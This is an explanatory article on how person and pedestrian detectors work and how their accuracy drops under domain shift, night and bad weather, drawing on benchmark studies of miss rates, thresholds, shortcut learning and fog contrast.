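# Reliability of person detectors under domain shift and out-of-distribution inputs

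## What does a person detector do, and when is an image unlike its training data?

A person detector is software that reports whether and where people appear in sensor data, usually by drawing a box around each one. Carmakers use such detectors to trigger emergency braking, security firms to watch entrances, and robot builders to keep machines away from workers. To build one, engineers collect images, annotators draw a box around every person in them, and a training program adjusts a neural network until its boxes agree with the annotators' boxes. The detector usually works well on images like those in the training set, but engineers have to measure its accuracy separately on other images, such as those from a winter night or from a country where people dress differently.

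### From pixels to boxes

A car's camera captches a street scene in which a woman is stepping off the kerb. The software receives the image as a grid of about six million numbers, one for each of three colours at each of 2048 by 1024 pixels. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) describes a generic detector that processes such an image in a few steps.

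The backbone, a stack of learned filters, first turns pixels into features, which are numbers that respond to edges and textures in the early layers and to larger patterns, such as a head above shoulders, in the later ones. Developers usually start with a backbone already trained to classify everyday photographs. Smaller networks, called heads, then use the features to estimate, for each position in the image, how likely it is that a person's centre lies there, how tall that person is, and how far to shift the centre. Each plausible centre yields a candidate box, and its likelihood becomes the box's confidence score, between 0 and 1.

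The woman on the kerb now has several boxes, because neighbouring positions all respond to her. A clean-up step, non-maximum suppression, keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box that overlaps it too much, and repeats this with the boxes that remain. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area that both boxes cover ÷ area that at least one of them covers

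IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. A box of the right size that sits a third of its width too far to one side has an IoU of 0.5. Finally, the software discards every box whose score is below a threshold and outputs a list of the rest.

The clean-up step can remove correct detections of people. *Coordinate Frame Recovery, Per Class NMS and Null Return Modelling* (2026) covers a roadside detector that uses lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. With an overlap limit of 0.3 for every kind of object, the software treated two pedestrians less than a metre apart as duplicates and dropped one. Raising the limit to 0.7 for pedestrians only increased the detector's overall score from 0.08 to 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. With no clean-up, the score was 0.04.

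*Faster R-CNN* (2015) belongs to an older two-stage family, in which one network proposes regions that might hold an object and another classifies them. One-stage detectors predict boxes and classes together, which is faster. Some recent models, including *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), learn to give a single box per object, so they need no separate step to remove duplicates. All of these detectors attach a score to each box, and someone has to choose the score threshold for keeping a box.

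An image classifier assigns a label, such as "person", to a whole picture. A person detector must also locate each person with a box, so it has to get both the number of people and the position of each box right.

### Detection, identification, categorisation

Detection means establishing whether a person is present, identification means establishing who the person is, and categorisation means establishing what kind of person they are. The three are easy to confuse because the same camera, and often the same product, is used for all of them.

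The EU's AI Act defines biometric identification and categorisation separately. Under *Article 3*, biometric identification means establishing who someone is by comparing their biometric data with the data of individuals in a database. Verification is a one-to-one comparison, as when a phone checks its owner's face. A biometric categorisation system uses biometric data to assign people to categories, and *Recital 16* lists sex, age, hair colour, religion and political orientation as examples. Article 3 does not define plain detection, which needs no database of known individuals and no categories beyond "person" and "not a person".

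Results on one of these tasks are not evidence about the others. A detector that finds 99 people out of 100 may be very poor at telling a child from a short adult, because its detection score does not measure that ability.

Many systems also rely on a proxy, a measurable feature that stands in for what the system is trying to determine. Body heat is a proxy for a person's presence, because a thermal camera records infrared radiation and people are usually warmer than the street behind them. Gait, the way someone walks, is a proxy for identity. Another recital of the Act, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, lists gait with body shape and posture as a feature for establishing identity.

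Using heat as a proxy for a person adds a source of error, because a warm shape may be a horse even if the camera measures its temperature perfectly. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, describes an imaginary lender who finds that applicants in Oxford shoes repay their loans and applicants in sneakers default, and begins to lend by footwear. Soon every applicant wears Oxfords, but nobody has become more creditworthy, so shoes no longer predict repayment even though the lender still identifies them correctly. Few people change their body heat in response to a camera, but the link between heat and a person also depends on circumstances such as the weather.

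### Counting hits, misses and false detections

Researchers score a detector by comparing its boxes with the annotators'. By the usual rule, a box is correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with an annotated person is at least 0.5 and no better box has already matched that person. Any other box is a false detection, and any person left without a match is a miss. A badly placed box therefore counts as both a false detection and a miss, even though the detector responded to a real person.

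Three ratios follow from the counts:

- precision = correct boxes ÷ all boxes reported
- recall = people found ÷ people present
- miss rate = people missed ÷ people present, or 1 − recall

Suppose a test set contains 200 people and the detector reports 180 boxes, of which 160 are correct. Recall is 160 ÷ 200, or 80%, and the miss rate is 20%, or 40 people. Precision is 160 ÷ 180, or 89%, because the other 20 boxes are false detections with nobody in them. A report that gives only recall or only precision leaves out one of these two kinds of error. Accuracy has no natural definition here, because nobody can count the empty places where the detector rightly reported nothing. Researchers often give the number of false detections per image instead.

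Benchmarks usually summarize precision and recall in one number. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, plotted for one class of object as the confidence threshold is lowered. The mean over all classes is mAP, which equals average precision for a detector whose only class is "person". mAP50 counts a box as correct if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5. Scores on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, usually also average over stricter IoU requirements, so they are lower. The scores of 40.9 to 57.5 (out of 100) that Jocher and colleagues report for YOLO26 are averaged this way and are not comparable with mAP50 scores reported elsewhere.

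### What the threshold trades

mAP describes a detector across all thresholds, while a car runs at one. Go back to the 200 people, and say the 180 boxes were those with scores above 0.5. At a threshold of 0.2 the list might grow to 260 boxes with 180 correct: recall rises to 90% and precision drops to 69%. At 0.8 it might shrink to 120 boxes with 116 correct, for a precision of 97% and a miss rate of 42%. The network is the same in all three cases.

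Real detectors move about as much. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, ran eight of them on images from 31 European cities containing 194,909 annotated pedestrians, all more than 60 pixels tall. Four of the eight give an idea of the spread in miss rates:

| Detector | Threshold 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 1.2% | 5.6% | 8.1% | 10.8% |
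| F2DNet | 3.6% | 11.4% | 20.1% | 39.5% |
| MGAN | 15.1% | 41.9% | 44.4% | 47.0% |
| YOLOv12-S, not tuned for pedestrians | 5.9% | 19.8% | 31.3% | 62.0% |

A score of 0.5 does not mean the same thing for every detector. When the score threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.75, MGAN's miss rate hardly changes, while YOLOv12-S's triples. The study does not count false detections, so it does not show how much a higher threshold reduces them.

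Even at a threshold of 0, some people are still missed, because a threshold can only discard boxes and the earlier steps produced no box that overlapped these people enough. Feifel and colleagues examined 348 clearly visible people at least 190 pixels tall, a height they estimate places a person within the braking distance of a car at 30 km/h. With the threshold at 0.01, seven of their 44 detectors still missed one person each, a miss rate of 0.29%. That rate is low, but the training and test images came from the same collection.

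Lowering a detector's threshold so that it misses fewer objects also produces more false alarms. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) measured this with YOLOv8x, a standard detector. A threshold chosen on clear-day driving images to miss no more than 20% of objects missed 28–36% at night. New thresholds for night images brought the misses back to 20% but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. A car could not brake for that many false alarms in every frame, so lowering the threshold was not a workable solution for driving. The figures cover vehicles and other road objects as well as people, so they are not miss rates for pedestrians.

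Taylor and colleagues propose setting the threshold from λ, the number of false alarms an operator would accept to avoid one miss. If a box has probability p of holding a real object, keeping it adds 1 − p expected false alarms. Dropping it adds p expected misses, which are as bad as λp false alarms. Keeping the box is therefore the better choice when p ≥ 1/(1 + λ). An operator who would accept 19 false alarms per miss should keep every box with a probability of 5% or more. The rule requires p to be a real probability, which a raw confidence score often is not.

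Researchers also choose thresholds that no product would use. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.001 because a conventional value would have removed the weak detections under study. Readers therefore need to know the threshold to interpret a published miss rate.

### Three ways for the data to change

Let x be an image and y the correct answer, meaning the boxes an annotator would draw. Then p(x) describes how often different images occur, and p(y) describes how often people are present. p(y | x) describes the correct answer for a given image, and p(x | y) describes what images look like given the people in them. *Dive into Deep Learning* classifies changes between training and use by which of these distributions changes.

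**Covariate shift** occurs when the distribution of images, p(x), changes but the correct output for a given image, p(y | x), stays the same. The standard example, given by Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, is a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. A pedestrian's correct label and box are the same in the dark as in daylight. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a dog that sits on grass in the training images and wears a raincoat against a dark background in the test. The equivalent for a person detector is a person in unfamiliar clothing. The detector can still fail when the correct answer is unchanged, because it has learned only an approximation to that answer, fitted where it had examples.

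In **label shift**, p(y) changes and p(x | y) stays the same. People look as they did before but appear more or less often. Suppose the 200 people in the worked case came from 1,000 city images, and the detector is then used on a country road, where 1,000 images contain 20 people. At the same recall, it finds 16 of them. If it still makes about 20 false detections on the background, precision falls from 89% to 44%, even though the detector recognises people as well as before.

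In **concept shift**, p(y | x) changes, so the same image has a different correct answer. For example, one team of annotators might label a cyclist as a person, while another gives riders a separate class. A detector trained on the first team's labels will score lower on the second team's test, even if the images are the same.

Other authors use these terms differently. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) uses "semantic (label) shift" to mean that new classes appear, and Tamang and colleagues use "concept/semantic shift" to mean much the same thing. Raschka (2024), in *Machine Learning Q and AI*, reserves "domain shift" for cases where p(x) and p(y | x) both change, and notes that usage is inconsistent.

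In the broader sense, domain shift is any difference between the conditions of the training data and those of use while the task stays the same. It often combines more than one kind of shift. A detector trained on summer days in Madrid and used on winter nights in Oslo has to handle darkness and heavy coats, which are covariate shift, and probably emptier streets, which are label shift. The training examples are useful only if something stays fixed. *Dive into Deep Learning* illustrates this with a world in which the labels "cat" and "dog" swap overnight. The images are unchanged, but every answer is now wrong, and no method could detect the swap from the images alone. Any claim that a detector will work in new conditions therefore rests on an assumption about what stays the same.

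### One strange image

Domain shift is a property of a whole dataset, while an out-of-distribution input is a single input that the training data do not represent. Either can occur without the other. A man in a carnival costume may be out of distribution even on a sunny day in the city where the detector was trained. Conversely, when a detector moves from daytime to night-time use, many images show people under bright street lamps, which the training set may have covered well enough. An input can also be unusual because of the kind of object it shows. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) contrasts night-time use, where the categories may be familiar but the conditions are not, with the appearance of a category the system never learned, such as a bicycle.

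An input can be unfamiliar to a model even when it falls within the conditions the model is meant to handle. Hodge and colleagues distinguish the operating conditions for which developers make safety claims from the part of those conditions that the model has actually learned. Their example is a traffic-sign reader for European cars. A Chinese sign lies outside the operating conditions, so the developers' claims don't cover it. A rare European sign lies inside them, but the model may not have learned it from the few training images available. Similarly, a person detector sold for use by day and night but trained mostly on daytime images may not have learned to detect a pedestrian on an unlit road, even though the developers' claims cover that case.

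## Why do image classifiers fail on images unlike their training data?

Training adjusts a network until its average error on a fixed collection of images is small. Many different networks can achieve this small error, and some do badly when the light, the background or the camera changes. Most experiments on these failures use image classifiers, which are easier to train and test than detectors. But a detector's backbone usually starts out as a classifier, and detectors fail in much the same ways.

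### Rare conditions count for little

For each training image the program computes a loss, a number that grows with the network's error, and it changes the network to reduce the average. Researchers call this empirical risk minimisation. Sorting the images by condition gives the same average in another form:

average loss = sum over conditions of (share of images × average loss in that condition)

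If 2% of the training images show snow, a change that reduces the loss by 0.01 on every other image lowers the average loss even if it raises the loss on the snow images by 0.4. A large network can often fit both groups, but then there may be too few snow images for it to learn what people in snow have in common.

Test scores follow the same arithmetic:

total miss rate = sum over conditions of (share of people × miss rate in that condition)

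Suppose a detector misses 5% of people by day and 40% at night, and all images contain about the same number of people. On a test set with 5% night images, its miss rate is 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 40% = 6.75%. A customer who runs it at night half the time will see a miss rate of 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 40% = 22.5%. The 6.75% is correct for the test set's mix of day and night, but nobody can work out the night rate from it. Halving the misses at night would lower the test set miss rate by one percentage point, and so would cutting the daytime rate from 5% to just under 4%. If customers judge the detector by its test set miss rate, the developer has no reason to prefer the first improvement.

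One way to correct a mismatch between training and use is to weight each training image by its condition's share of the images in use divided by that condition's share of the training set. If night images make up 5% of the training set but 50% of the images in use, each night image counts 0.50 ÷ 0.05 = 10 times and each day image about half. This works if the training set has enough night images and they resemble those the detector will be used on. A training set of 1,000 images would have only 50 night images, and a network trained with each of them counted ten times may memorise them.

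If the training data contain no snow images, reweighting cannot correct for their absence, because the weight would require dividing by zero and there is no image to apply it to. The network's behavior in snow therefore has no effect on its loss. This violates what statisticians call positivity, the requirement that every condition that matters have some chance of appearing in the data. A test set without snow has the same problem. If half of a deployment takes place in snow and the detector misses 5% of people elsewhere, its total miss rate could be anywhere from 2.5% to 52.5%.

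Researchers have also tried replacing the average loss with objectives meant to produce models that work in new domains. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared such methods on seven image datasets and found that carefully implemented average-loss training did as well as the best of them.

### Shortcuts

A classifier can lower its training loss by using any feature that predicts the label in the training images, whether or not that feature belongs to the object. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call a decision rule a shortcut if it does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with every star in the top right or bottom left of its image and every moon in one of the other two corners. The network easily classified new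 images with the same layout, but it did no better than guessing when the researchers moved the shapes around.

The network could have solved the training task with any of at least three rules, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in those images favours shape, although people expect the network to use it. The network's design matters too, because a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in the image and so could not have used position in this way.

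Image classifiers can learn shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training images but not necessarily elsewhere. Geirhos and colleagues describe classifiers that recognise cows on grass but not on a beach, and one that labels an empty green hillside as grazing sheep. Another system that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because rates differ between hospitals. Texture can also be a shortcut, and standard networks classify a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. A person detector trained on street scenes could similarly come to rely on pavements and kerbs, and might then miss someone lying in a field.

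More data of the same kind does not remove a shortcut. *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022) proves that the best possible predictor for one distribution can be nearly perfect there and fail on another. The proof concerns the true average loss rather than an estimate from a sample, so even unlimited data from the first distribution would not help. In practice, a large dataset can also lack variety. *Descriptor* (2026), which introduces an infrared driving dataset, reports tests of detectors trained on one infrared dataset and evaluated on the others. Models trained on LLVIP did poorly on the other datasets, even though LLVIP is far larger than most of them.

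### Equal scores, different networks

Two networks trained in the same way on the same images often fail in different ways, so shortcuts in the data are not the whole explanation. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets such things as the network's starting values.

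The copies averaged 75.9% correct on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions of them, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs was almost no help in predicting its score on the pixelated ones. The researchers also tested the copies on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. Two copies gave different answers on 51% of ObjectNet images, compared with 25% of ImageNet photographs from the same categories.

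D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, meaning that the training procedure can return many networks with equally good scores and has no basis for selecting among them. They distinguish it from the case of the pneumonia classifier, where the predictor with the best score has to use the misleading feature. In an underspecified problem, a network that relies on the right features may score just as well as the others, but the procedure returns it only by chance. An extra test in the new condition can then identify a better network without reducing accuracy on images like the training data.

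The effect also occurs without artificial damage to images. Ten retinal classifiers that differed only in the random seed for their last training stage had more varied results on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) still finds models with similar validation scores that differ noticeably on test groups. A supplier who retrains a person detector with a new seed may therefore change how it behaves at night without changing its benchmark score.

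### The first benchmarks

In 2019 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich released ImageNet-C, which became the standard test of how classifiers handle corrupted images. It applies 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, simulated snow and compression, to ImageNet's validation photographs, each at five strengths. The correct labels stay the same, and developers are not supposed to train on the 15 corruptions. D'Amour and colleagues tested copies of ResNet-50 at the highest strength, and accuracy fell from 75.9% on the original photographs to 60.7% with changed brightness, 10.0% with motion blur and 9.1% with altered contrast.

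ImageNetV2 is a set of new, undamaged test photographs that Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected by following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) notes that small differences in how researchers rebuilt such test sets were enough to change accuracy substantially. New photographs can therefore introduce a shift even when they are meant to come from the same domain.

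WILDS, a later collection, takes its shifts from real applications. One task is to identify animals in camera-trap photos from locations absent from the training data. Another is to classify satellite images taken years after the training images. This task is scored by accuracy in the world region where the classifier does worst, because an average could hide poor results there. A third is to detect tumours in tissue samples from a new hospital, which stains and photographs its samples differently.

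Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, brought the ImageNet-C design to detectors. They applied the 15 corruptions at five strengths to three collections of photographs and averaged the detection score over all 75 combinations. Faster R-CNN, the two-stage detector, lost between 40% and 67% of its score:

| Test images | Undamaged | Corrupted | Share kept |
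|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC, everyday photographs | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60% |
| COCO, everyday photographs | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50% |
| Cityscapes, street scenes | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33% |

The PASCAL scores use the 0.5 overlap rule, while the other two average over stricter rules, so only the last column can be compared across rows. The loss may be greatest on Cityscapes because it contains many small objects.

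Larger changes in pixel values did not reliably cause larger drops in the detector's score. A few scattered noisy pixels hurt the detector badly, while fog, which alters every pixel but leaves edges and local patterns mostly intact, did less harm. To test the role of texture, Michaelis and colleagues also trained the detector on the original images plus a copy of each with its texture replaced by that of a randomly chosen painting. The score on corrupted Cityscapes images rose from 12.2 to 17.2, and the score on undamaged images barely changed, from 36.4 to 36.3. Reliance on texture seems to account for some of the loss, but corruption still cut the detector's score by more than half.

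### Pedestrian detectors in other cities

In *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection*, Hasan, Liao and colleagues (2020) trained detectors on one pedestrian dataset and tested them on another, with no adaptation. This changes the streets, the people and the camera, which artificial corruptions leave the same. The datasets include Caltech, from ten hours of driving in Los Angeles, and CityPersons, from 27 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries. They measured the log-average miss rate, an average of the miss rates at thresholds that allow between 0.01 and 1 false detection per image, for people at least 50 pixels tall and mostly visible.

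All the detectors in the table were tested on the Caltech test images. Some are designed specifically for pedestrians, for example with preset box shapes that fit a standing person. The others are general detectors.

| Detector | Design | Trained on Caltech | Trained on CityPersons |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGCNet | tailored | 4.1% | 10.2% |
| CSP | tailored | 5.0% | 12.1% |
| ALFNet | tailored | 6.1% | 17.8% |
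| Faster R-CNN, older backbone | tailored | 8.7% | 21.1% |
| Faster R-CNN, older backbone | general | 12.2% | 17.6% |
| Faster R-CNN, newer backbone | general | 9.7% | 11.8% |
| Cascade R-CNN | general | 6.2% | 8.8% |

All the tailored detectors missed more than twice as many people when they were trained on the other dataset. Cascade R-CNN, which ranked in the middle when trained on Caltech, became the best. It uses the same backbone as BGCNet, so the backbone does not explain the difference. The two older versions of Faster R-CNN make the cleanest comparison because they differ only in tailoring. Tailoring lowered the miss rate from 12.2% to 8.7% when the training and test images came from the same dataset, but raised it from 17.6% to 21.1% when they came from different datasets.

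Hasan and colleagues conclude that general detectors transfer better than those tailored to pedestrians. Their results support this as a tendency, with exceptions. When trained on Caltech and tested on CityPersons, the tailored Faster R-CNN had a miss rate of 46.9%, compared with 52.4% for the general version. When trained on CrowdHuman, a collection of crowd photographs from the web, and tested on CityPersons, the tailored detector CSP had a miss rate of 11.8%, compared with 15.1% for the general detector Cascade R-CNN.

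Training data affected the results more than detector design did. Every detector trained on Caltech missed at least 36% of people in CityPersons, while Cascade R-CNN trained on CityPersons missed 11.2%. Caltech's training set is small and uniform, with only 1,273 different people, against 19,238 in CityPersons. Cascade R-CNN did better on Caltech after training on CrowdHuman's more varied images (missing 3.4% of people) than after training on Caltech's own (6.2%).

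Even similar datasets can differ enough to affect a detector's accuracy. *Pedestrian Detection* (2022) notes that CityPersons closely resembles EuroCity Persons in camera position, resolution and region. Yet in Hasan and colleagues' tests on EuroCity Persons, Cascade R-CNN had a miss rate of 17.4% when trained on CityPersons and 6.9% when trained on EuroCity Persons.

Varied training images also helped a more recent detector, YOLOv7. In *Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception*, Bhowmick, Özeren and colleagues (2026) trained it from scratch seven times to find pedestrians, each time on a different set of images. They report that the detector was more robust when trained on a mix of computer-generated and real street scenes than on real ones alone. In a parallel test with lidar, changing the dataset hurt detection more than it did with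 camera images.

Datasets also name and group objects differently, which could explain some of the lost score. Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026) tested this for all objects, not just people, in *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*. They trained the same kind of detector on each of four datasets. Each detector scored between 0.20 and 0.40 on its own dataset and between 0.015 and 0.29 on the others. Accepting labels with a similar meaning raised the cross-dataset scores by at most 0.04, so most of the loss had other causes.

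### What large pretrained models have changed

The classifiers of 2019 learned from about a million labelled photographs. Many models now start from hundreds of millions or billions of captioned web images, as OpenAI's CLIP did in 2021, so their training data includes conditions that were once absent. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched a public web collection of this kind and easily found noisy, blurred and compressed pictures like those in ImageNet-C. A good score on ImageNet-C therefore no longer shows that such a model can handle images unlike its training data.

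Researchers made six new distortions that are rare even on the web. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of other small pictures, and another covers it with stickers. A large model that classified 99.8% of the undistorted images correctly, choosing from only 16 categories, got 88.2% right with a checkerboard of light and dark squares, 45.2% with the mosaic and 24.6% with the stickers. After further training on these distortions, it reached 97.8%, 80.6% and 67.4%. The distorted images therefore still contained much of the information needed to classify them, but the model had lacked examples to learn from.

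Li and colleagues also showed the images to 19 people in a laboratory. The best models matched or beat the best human observers overall, so people no longer always cope better than models with strange images. But the models and the people made different mistakes, so it is hard to predict from human experience where a model will fail.

Models such as CLIP may do well in new conditions because they can generalise, or because their training data already covered those conditions. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) reports that CLIP's accuracy hardly fell when the images most similar to the test images were removed from its training data, so near-copies cannot be the main explanation for its performance. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) tests whether a model can recognise sketches of things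 that appeared in its training data only in other styles. Accuracy was 19.5% after training on natural photographs alone and 36.9% after adding varied styles, including sketches of other things. Training with sketches of the tested classes gave 44.3%, the best the model could achieve. By analogy, a detector trained on people in sunshine and cars in snow may do fairly well on people in snow, though probably less well than one trained on people in snow.

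Pretraining did not remove underspecification either. D'Amour and colleagues repeated their test with a model pretrained on 300 million images. Its accuracy on pixelated photographs was much higher, at 55.5%, but the accuracy of its copies still varied about 20 times as much on images with altered contrast as on ordinary images.

Large models can help detectors handle unfamiliar conditions, but not consistently. *MV2GF* (2026) locates pedestrians by combining views from several cameras, using features from a large pretrained model of scene geometry. It beat earlier methods on most tests with camera arrangements absent from training. *SULAND v2* (2026), a study of landmine detection from drones and ground robots, found that larger models did not consistently help when the site changed.

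Researchers seem to expect detectors to score much lower on unfamiliar images, judging by a measure still in use in October 2026. *RT-DETR-World* (2026) presents a detector that finds objects named in text, and tests it on COCO-O, a version of COCO with natural changes in appearance and context. The paper reports "effective robustness", which is the COCO-O score minus 0.45 times the COCO score. A detector that scores 50 on COCO and 30 on COCO-O has an effective robustness of 30 − 22.5 = 7.5, which is positive even though its score is 40% lower on COCO-O.

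### Does accuracy in familiar conditions predict accuracy elsewhere?

Subtracting a fixed share of the familiar score makes sense only if the two scores usually rise and fall together. The main evidence that they do comes from Miller and colleagues, who trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks, and tested each on images from the training domain and from another. They plotted the two accuracies against each other on the probit scale, which converts 50% to 0, 84% to 1 and 97.7% to 2.

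The points lay close to a straight line. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation among 219 models on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, and for 98.4% of the variation on the satellite images. Training longer, using more images from the same domain or changing the network's size only moved a model along the line. Accuracy was lower in the new domain, so the line ran below the diagonal, but the drop was predictable.

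Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why this might happen. Imagine two classes as two round clouds of points in a space with very many dimensions, and a classifier as a flat boundary between them. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their width by γ, and also pushes them in a random direction. With so many dimensions, a random push is almost always nearly parallel to the boundary, so it hardly affects accuracy. What remains is

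probit(accuracy elsewhere) ≈ (α ÷ γ) × probit(accuracy at home)

With α ÷ γ = 0.7, a classifier that is 95% accurate on images like its training data is about 88% accurate on shifted images, and one that is 99% accurate drops to about 95%. This result assumes that the shift is independent of the classifier. Moving cows from meadows to beaches breaks that assumption for a classifier that relies on grass, because it changes the feature the classifier uses.

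The same study contains counterexamples. On the tumour images, models that were 95% accurate for familiar hospitals scored between about 50%, no better than guessing, and 95% for a new hospital. For small photographs with random noise added, the line explained only 44% of the variation.

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found cases where accuracy on familiar data rises as accuracy on unfamiliar data falls. They took ten networks trained on the tumour images and retrained only the last layer, with different seeds and for one to ten passes through the data. As training continued, accuracy often rose slightly on images from familiar hospitals and fell on images from the new one. The pattern was clearer among another 24,000 models trained to rely on different features. It also appeared, to varying degrees, in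 four of five other datasets. They argue that earlier studies could miss it because those studies compared finished models of different designs instead of following each model through training.

Shortcuts can make a classifier less accurate in a new domain as it becomes more accurate in the training domain. If a background appears with cows in the training domain but with horses in the new one, relying more on that background raises accuracy in the first and lowers it in the second. Bad labels can have a similar effect. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can make the correlation between accuracy in the two domains negative. The evidence is a proof for linear classifiers and experiments on real data.

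The evidence for detectors is also mixed. In Michaelis and colleagues' tests, a stronger backbone raised scores on undamaged and corrupted COCO images by about the same amount. But BGCNet and Cascade R-CNN swapped ranks when Hasan and colleagues changed the training city, and the landmine detectors in *SULAND v2* changed rank at the new site. A large difference in accuracy on familiar images is therefore some reason to expect a difference on unfamiliar ones, but a lead of a few points among the top pedestrian detectors is a weak basis for choosing one.

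The line is also of limited use for prediction because its slope and height differ from one shift to the next. To find them for winter nights in Oslo, an engineer has to test several models on labelled images from those nights. Some methods estimate accuracy in a new domain without labels from it, but *ODP-Bench* (2025), which compares them, finds that they fail on datasets with strong misleading correlations.

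## How much detection is lost at night and in fog, rain and snow?

A camera records less information about a person at night or in fog than on a clear day, and better lamps or sensors help with this. A detector can also miss a visible person because it was trained on too few images from these conditions, in which case more varied training images help. Most published tests measure the combined effect of the two problems.

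### What the camera loses in the dark and in the wet

A camera pixel counts photons, which arrive at random. If a pixel receives N photons on average, the count typically varies by about √N between exposures. Suppose a coat is 5% brighter than the hedge behind it. By day, with 10,000 photons per pixel, the difference is 500 photons and the noise is about 100. At night, with 100 photons per pixel, the difference is 5 and the noise is about 10, so a single pixel is no longer enough to distinguish the coat from the hedge.

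Amplifying the signal doesn't help, because it amplifies the noise too. A longer exposure collects more light but smears anything that moves across the image. If a car turns at 20 degrees per second and the exposure lasts a thirtieth of a second, the scene shifts by 0.67 degrees. In an image 2048 pixels wide that covers 50 degrees, the scene smears by about 27 pixels, while a pedestrian 30 metres away is only about 39 pixels wide. Oncoming headlights add glare, because some of their light scatters inside the lens and brightens nearby pixels.

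Raindrops on the lens or windscreen blur patches of the image, and a wet road reflects lamps and people. Falling snow hides parts of a person. Snow on the ground covers kerbs and markings that a detector may rely on, but its bright background can make people in dark clothing easier to see. Thermal cameras don't need visible light, but weather causes problems for them too.

### How fog removes contrast

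Fog droplets scatter light out of the path between a person and the camera, and they scatter daylight into that path. The standard model is

I = Jt + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

Here J is the brightness the camera would record without fog, I is the brightness it actually records, and A is the brightness of the fog. The transmission t is the share of the person's light that reaches the camera from distance d, and β describes how dense the fog is.

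Take a coat with brightness J₁ in front of a wall with brightness J₂, at nearly the same distance. The fog adds the same A(1 − t) to both, so this term cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

I₁ − I₂ = (J₁ − J₂)t

The difference between coat and wall therefore shrinks by the factor t. Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, which makes β about 3 divided by the visibility. When visibility is 50 metres, β is 0.06 per metre, so at 30 metres from the camera t = exp(−0.06 × 30), or about 17%. A coat and wall that differ by 102 of the camera's 255 brightness levels in clear air would differ by about 17 levels under these conditions.

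| Distance to the person | Visibility 200 m | Visibility 50 m | Visibility 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 86% | 55% | 22% |
| 20 m | 74% | 30% | 5% |
| 30 m | 64% | 17% | 1% |
| 50 m | 47% | 5% | under 0.1% |

The percentages differ so much that "fog" in a test report means little unless the report also gives the visibility and the distance.

Given A and t, software can reverse the formula to recover J, but this means dividing by t, which multiplies the camera's noise by about six at 17% transmission. The model also assumes daylight and uniform fog. At night, a car's headlamps light up the fog in front of it, so A varies across the scene.

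### Detectors trained on clear days

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five models to detect cars, buses, trucks and people, using 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a collection of American driving videos. They tested the models, without adapting them to the new conditions, on fog, rain, snow and night images from ACDC, a collection made mainly in Switzerland. Three of the models are fast one-stage detectors from the YOLO family, and the other two are Faster R-CNN and DETR, which uses a transformer.

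The headline result is a loss of up to 62.9% at night. This is DETR's relative drop in mAP50, averaged over the four classes, and DETR was already weak in clear weather, with an mAP50 of 0.28 against 0.56 to 0.68 for the others. The losses for people alone are smaller:

| Detector | People, fog | People, rain | People, snow | People, night | All four classes, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n (small) | 13% | 27% | 9% | 42% | 58% |
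| YOLOv8m | 10% | 24% | 11% | 35% | 53% |
| YOLO11m | 10% | 24% | 10% | 35% | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 9% | 21% | 4% | 37% | 50% |
| DETR | 11% | 27% | 1% | 49% | 63% |

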